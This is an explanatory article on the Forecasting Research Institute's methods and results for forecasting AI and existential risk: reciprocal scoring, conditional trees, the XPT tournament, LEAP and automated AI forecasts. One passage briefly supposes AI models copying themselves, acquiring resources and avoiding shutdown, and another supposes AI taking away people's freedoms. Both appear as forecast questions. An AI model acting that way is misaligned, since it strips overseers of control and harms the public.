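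Later research supports parts of the ranking. One study of 114 European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that stricter mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. But several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the forecasters had ranked them as the best single policy. The researchers point out that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real American ones. That may explain the different results, but it also shows how hard it is to prove a counterfactual forecast wrong.

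### When both teams are wrong

Two teams can agree because both are right or because both made the same mistake. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 Astral Codex Ten blog post that was otherwise enthusiastic about the method, pointed out that forecasters could reproduce the findings of a leading study on COVID-19 policies by looking it up. If both teams did that, their agreement would add nothing to the study.

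As a group, the forecasters greatly underestimated how many Americans would die in the pandemic. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, with a 95% chance of fewer than 300,000, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Their ranking of policies could still be right, since a deadlier pandemic might raise the benefits of most of them together. But readers could not have told from the teams' strong agreement that they were too optimistic about the pandemic.

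Some forecasters also gave forecasts that differed from their own beliefs. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes done this, by about 15% on average. Asked why, seven said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four said they had suspected the other team of bias.

The mathematical argument for reciprocal scoring largely assumes this problem away. In the researchers' model, a forecaster loses

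α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + C(e),

where f is her forecast, θ is the truth, f̄ is the average forecast and C(e) is the cost of her effort. The numbers α and π measure how much she cares about the truth and about the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say. The model assumes that everyone's evidence is right on average, so these two things are the same and she reports her honest belief.

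Suppose that everyone's evidence overstates a death toll by 100,000 and only one forecaster realises it. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, her best forecast corrects only half the error. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she corrects only a quarter. So while bigger prizes can encourage more effort, they also give people a stronger reason to keep quiet when they think everyone else is wrong. This is a serious weakness when forecasting unprecedented risks, where the most valuable forecast may come from a lone dissenter.

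In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement "may reflect shared misconceptions". They call reciprocal scoring a "silver-standard" measure, the gold standard being to check forecasts against events. They say people should trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias or helps predict real outcomes. To test this, they propose "shadowing", or pairing each question that will eventually resolve with a reciprocal question about the same event. Researchers could then measure how quickly the two kinds of forecast diverge as the questions look further ahead.

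They expect reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones over long horizons, because people scored within days should be more careful than people who must wait decades. In their illustration, short-run accuracy is multiplied by d raised to the square root of the number of years, with d guessed to be 0.75 for ordinary forecasts and 0.9 for reciprocal ones. After 25 years, ordinary forecasts would keep about 24% of their short-run accuracy and reciprocal forecasts about 59%. Quick feedback may well make people more careful, but they learn from it about other forecasters, and there is little reason to think they would learn much about the distant future.

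### Choosing questions with conditional trees

Forecasters can also approach a distant question by looking for events whose outcomes will be known soon and should change their answer. A conditional tree sets these events out as branches. For example, forecasters might start with whether AI becomes good at software engineering by 2030, then estimate how likely very fast economic growth is in each case, and then how likely a catastrophe is at the end of each path.

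Karger and his coauthors propose to judge a branching question by its evidence ratio. A panel of forecasters estimates the probability of a later event X twice, once supposing that an earlier event A happens and once supposing that it doesn't. The ratio is

|mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not A)| ÷ (ε + average spread).

The spread is the average of the standard deviations of the forecasters' answers on the two branches. The small constant ε keeps the ratio from becoming infinite when everyone agrees. A high ratio means that the answer to the early question would change the panel's forecasts a lot and that its members largely agree on what their new forecasts would be.

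In the paper's example, A is an AI system scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and X is annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045. The probability of X is 45% if A happens and 10% if it doesn't. The paper gives no spread for these figures, but if it were 10 percentage points on both branches, the evidence ratio would be 35 ÷ 10 = 3.5, ignoring ε. In a second tree, A is the Boston Red Sox winning baseball's World Series. The probability of X is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero.

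The ratio has two drawbacks. It ignores how likely A is, so an event that would transform everyone's views can score very well even if it will almost certainly never happen. The paper gives the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, and advises question writers to look for events that are both informative and reasonably likely. The ratio also rewards agreement, so a panel that shares a mistaken theory may give high scores to questions that matter only if the theory is true.

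### Conditional trees for AI risk

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes FRI's trial of the method between May 2022 and October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking what events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They counted a fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Eight forecasters, whom the paper describes as superforecasters, then judged how much the answer to each question would change their minds.

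Instead of the evidence ratio, the team used a measure called value of information, which takes account of how likely the event is. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 2%. An event with a 10% chance might raise that to 11% if it happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't, so learning the answer would change her estimate by 1.8 percentage points on average. An event with a 0.1% chance that would raise the risk to 50% would change it by only about 0.1 points on average. (These numbers are invented, and averaging the changes is only one way to measure value of information.)

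The researchers compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

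The comparison was fairly easy to win, because people on forecasting platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The forecasters expected even the best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, to settle only about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with about 0.3% for the best platform question. They had to make some of these difficult judgments in a minute or less, and nobody will know whether they change their minds as predicted until the questions resolve.

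One of the most informative questions for both experts and superforecasters was whether, by 2030, AI systems would take away basic freedoms on a large scale, for example by stopping 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if this happened as if it didn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this odd, since such a warning might frighten governments into action. The institute replied that only four to six experts had judged each question, and that in another of its studies a similar group thought deadlier warnings would lower the risk. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the question's exact wording, so a forecaster who sees a "warning sign" come true could still be unsure whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

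### From forecasts to policy

The 2022 paper uses reciprocal scoring and conditional trees as parts of a larger plan to help governments choose policies. Another part is a persuasion contest, in which each team writes explanations meant to improve the other team's forecasts. An explanation scores points equal to the reduction in its readers' squared error. If a reader moves from 30% to 50% and the event happens, her error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the explanation gains 0.24 points. If the event doesn't happen, her error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and the explanation loses 0.16 points, so teams are penalized for arguments that are persuasive but misleading.

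In another part of the plan, teams estimate how much each policy would reduce a risk and predict each other's estimates. Governments could then compare policies by how much risk they remove per dollar. This part has the least protection against shared error, because its estimates are counterfactual and can't be checked against later events.

Karger and his coauthors illustrate the possible gains with an imagined 10% risk of human extinction from biological threats by 2100. In their example, ordinary expert advice lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. They multiply that reduction by 1.2, 1.25, 1.1 and 1.3 for the four parts of their plan, which raises the reduction to 4.3 points and leaves a risk of 5.7%. They admit that the multipliers are guesswork, so the example explains why they thought the work was worth funding but isn't evidence that it would succeed.

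They advise people worried about the distant future to concentrate on the next few years, treating survival as a series of five-to-ten-year challenges and giving more weight to short-run forecasts on well-chosen questions than to any very long-run forecasts.

### The launch of FRI

Tetlock and several colleagues launched FRI in December 2022 to carry out this kind of research. The core team also included Karger, Josh Rosenberg, Tegan McCaslin, Michael Page and Zachary Jacobs. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for Tetlock's planning work from October 2021, gave the institute two grants totalling $6.3 million over three years. It added $10.1 million in February 2025.

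In its launch announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described a two-part strategy. The "foundational" part would fill gaps in the science, such as how to handle very unlikely events and outcomes that nobody can observe in time. The "translational" part would make forecasting more useful to decision-makers by finding better questions and mapping important disagreements.

FRI planned four projects. Two came directly from the 2022 paper: building conditional trees for AI risk, and finding ways to judge answers to far-future and unresolvable questions, including reciprocal scoring. The third was a quick, cheap test for identifying accurate forecasters, which would help because reciprocal scoring depends on having enough of them. The fourth was a series of "epistemic audits" to help organisations find the disagreements that matter most for their decisions. FRI also took on analysing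 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had finished shortly before the launch and had already used reciprocal scoring.

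## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and later forecasts of AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, had applied for funding for it in the summer of 2021. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published estimates of the risks facing humanity, and many people were citing them. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that these were one person's estimates, and that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought.

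### How the tournament worked

Eighty-nine superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the tournament. They all estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war and other causes would lead to a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or to extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. They gave these estimates for several dates up to 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost, and some answered all 45.

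The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and wrote more than five million words.

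FRI could not pay people for being right about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. According to Rose Hadshar's account, written with FRI, participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and their score depended on those predictions. People therefore had less reason to move their own forecasts towards the group's than in the earlier COVID-19 study by FRI's founders, but it also seems that no prize depended directly on their own long-range forecasts. FRI offered separate prizes for good written explanations.

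### What the two groups forecast

The table gives the median forecasts for AI. The experts here are the 30 or so who specialised in AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
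| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. But the two groups gave almost identical forecasts, of about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where past impacts give a base rate.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected it by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

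The groups also disagreed about what AI would do to the economy. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

People with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this score put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. This is not good evidence for the lower numbers. Superforecasters had higher scores because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than experts at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know each other's views, since they are a fairly small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

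The exact numbers may also depend heavily on how FRI asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An FRI employee, commenting on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but FRI had not tested this.

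### Why debate changed so few minds

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence as probability theory requires, because each side should then have learned something from the other. They think the result makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon embarrass them.

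In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were. This fits the explanation, but also others. For example, someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. Evidence about the most worried people also can't explain why the sceptics didn't change their forecasts.

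Participants commenting on FRI's announcement offered more mundane reasons. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own arguments. Another doubted that written comment threads were enough and had wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so fewer experts were left to persuade anyone.

The experts were an unrepresentative sample of their professions. About 42% said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement, so a different group of AI experts might have given quite different median forecasts.

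### The first questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and FRI scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain.

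Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than the other group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
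|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. In these examples superforecasters expected less change than experts, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. The overall tie between the groups may therefore be of little use in deciding which to believe on AI.

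Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's experts had lost to the same kind of rule twenty years earlier. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

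FRI had hoped to learn whether accurate short-run forecasters held distinctive views about the long run. So far, the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of the various risks by 2100 are all close to zero, and none is statistically significant. The forecasts of the best-scoring quarter of participants therefore don't support either the high or the low estimates of AI risk. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

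### The case against transferring a track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the XPT the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind. But they argue that governments should not base policy on its numbers, an objection that would apply even if the correlation had been strong.

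They first argue that skill at forecasting one kind of question is a reason to trust a forecaster only on sufficiently similar questions. If someone who is very good at predicting elections announced, without giving any evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI isn't similar enough to anything forecasters have predicted correctly. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates small impacts to large ones. People have proposed comparing AI extinction with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

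They add that scores can't reveal errors about very rare events. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of identifying the better one with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with a Brier score. Someone could therefore overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times over and still have an excellent record.

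These huge numbers depend on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference between the forecasters. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 100,000 shared questions would be enough with either score, and only the 1,000 or so with true probabilities below 1% would help detect the bias. A tournament of only rare events could therefore detect it with about 1,000 questions, which is a lot but feasible for FRI.

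Such a tournament would still cover ordinary rare events, so the objection rests mainly on the lack of a comparable class of events. Tetlock has argued that events which look unique usually belong to some wider class. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. This approach works less well for AI, because the classes people propose leave out the steps they disagree about. In Tetlock's 25-year follow-up, expertise helped with forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of changes to borders, which is another reason for caution.

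The remaining premise is that the outcome won't be known for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring might overcome this problem, but say it doesn't address the rarity of the event or the lack of comparable events. They also point out that later forecasters can look up the XPT's medians and try to match them.

Karger accepted that experts and superforecasters "might both be wrong", but argued that their forecasts were worth collecting anyway. He told Rodriguez and Harris that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, since they assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely state them. When probabilities are published for precisely defined outcomes, people can say whether they are more or less worried than the experts and explain why. He compared the published forecasts with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked economists'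 expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s.

This is a good reason to record beliefs, and it answers part of the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose forecasting as research. But it doesn't justify a government acting as if the risk were 3% rather than 0.38%. The comparison with inflation is also imperfect, because economists soon find out how far off their forecasts were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, recommends using forecasts of AGI to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than planning around a single estimate.

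### Bringing the two sides together again

After the XPT, FRI held a smaller, more intensive debate among 22 people, split between a concerned group of experts and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" covered both extinction and a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

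FRI wanted to know why such disagreements last. People might not understand each other's arguments, or might expect different things in the next few years. They might agree about the near future but disagree about what comes later, or they might have different views of the world that go well beyond AI.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. Different short-run expectations also explained little of it. Participants said how their views would change if particular events happened by 2030, and even the question expected to narrow the gap most would reduce it by only about one percentage point, from more than 20.

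That question still had some use. One of the events was an independent body concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this only about a 1% chance of happening, so they expected to learn almost nothing from it. But they said that if it did happen, they would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from about 0.1% to 1%.

The groups agreed more closely on some other questions than on their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI becomes dangerous. But a forecast for the next thousand years is even harder to check than one for 2100,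 and participants may have based their answers on little more than the length of the period.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's next large project put more weight on questions that would resolve soon. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began its surveys in June 2025 and will run for three years. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Narayanan was a coauthor of the paper. Because FRI surveys the same people repeatedly, it can score their forecasts and track how their views change.

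FRI's post *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that FRI had instead asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. Someone certain that 23% of panellists would choose that scenario would answer 23%, but so might someone who was very unsure. FRI corrected the wording.

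In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The XPT's AI experts had said 12% by 2100. Experts may have become less worried since 2022, but it is at least as likely that the estimates differ because different people were asked, since many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism.

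The estimates depended strongly on how fast AI improves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports a median for 2100 of 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. FRI also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and superforecasters gave it 70%. The outcome would provide little direct evidence about extinction, but researchers could score the forecast within their own careers.

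Panellists have begun to change their minds, which the XPT's debaters rarely did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports what happened when FRI repeated an early question about AI's impact by 2040. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, had risen from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common answer moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

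Forecasts may still be moving too slowly. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving one that year. He cites this as an example of forecasters underestimating AI, which he thinks they do every year. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern of the XPT's misses. Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail.

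### Automated forecasts of catastrophe

In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. FRI writes in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) that AIRO uses four leading models and reports the median of their answers. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with a short explanation. FRI repeats the exercise weekly, according to its project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

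| AI-caused catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. FRI also asked the models to assume that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts. This multiplied their estimate for 2030 by 1.42.

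FRI trusts the models mainly because AI has roughly matched superforecasters on its forecasting test, ForecastBench. This assumes that skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run risk, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor reject for people. The models' forecasts also aren't independent of human forecasts, since the models can find those in their searches. A clearer advantage of AIRO is that FRI can ask models about many more outcomes, dates and policies than people would have the patience to forecast.

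Alexander reports that about a year earlier FRI had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. FRI is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to test whether the models can also predict the effects of a decision, a skill that policy questions require. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one choice and play on from there many times, so they can observe counterfactual outcomes, which they can't do with real policies.

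### Is forecasting worth the money?

In 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether forecasting deserved its philanthropic funding. Critics said that reports of forecasts informing a policy or influencing someone's career weren't enough, because nobody had shown that the effect was large or even good. One argued that there was little case for the field without its claims about AI, so forecasting should have to compete with other AI work for money.

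Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, largely accepted that comparison. He said that most of FRI's funding had gone to projects about AI or to automating forecasting, and that funders should judge it mainly on those. He thought FRI resembled organisations that publish data for general use, such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are real but spread out and hard to measure. He said FRI had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that he couldn't give details for confidentiality reasons.

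He could discuss one example, in which XPT participants' prediction that AI would soon master most existing tests helped persuade Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to fund better ones. This is a believable but modest example of a useful forecast, and Coefficient Giving was also FRI's main backer. FRI shares its confidential evidence mostly with funders, so outsiders cannot check the larger claims.

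Rosenberg also conceded that forecasting had had far less impact than he had hoped. He had been "underwhelmed" by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI capabilities, which they often underestimated. He thought documenting this was useful, but that identifying people whose AI forecasts deserve trust would be much more useful. He said FRI was using LEAP to look for them.
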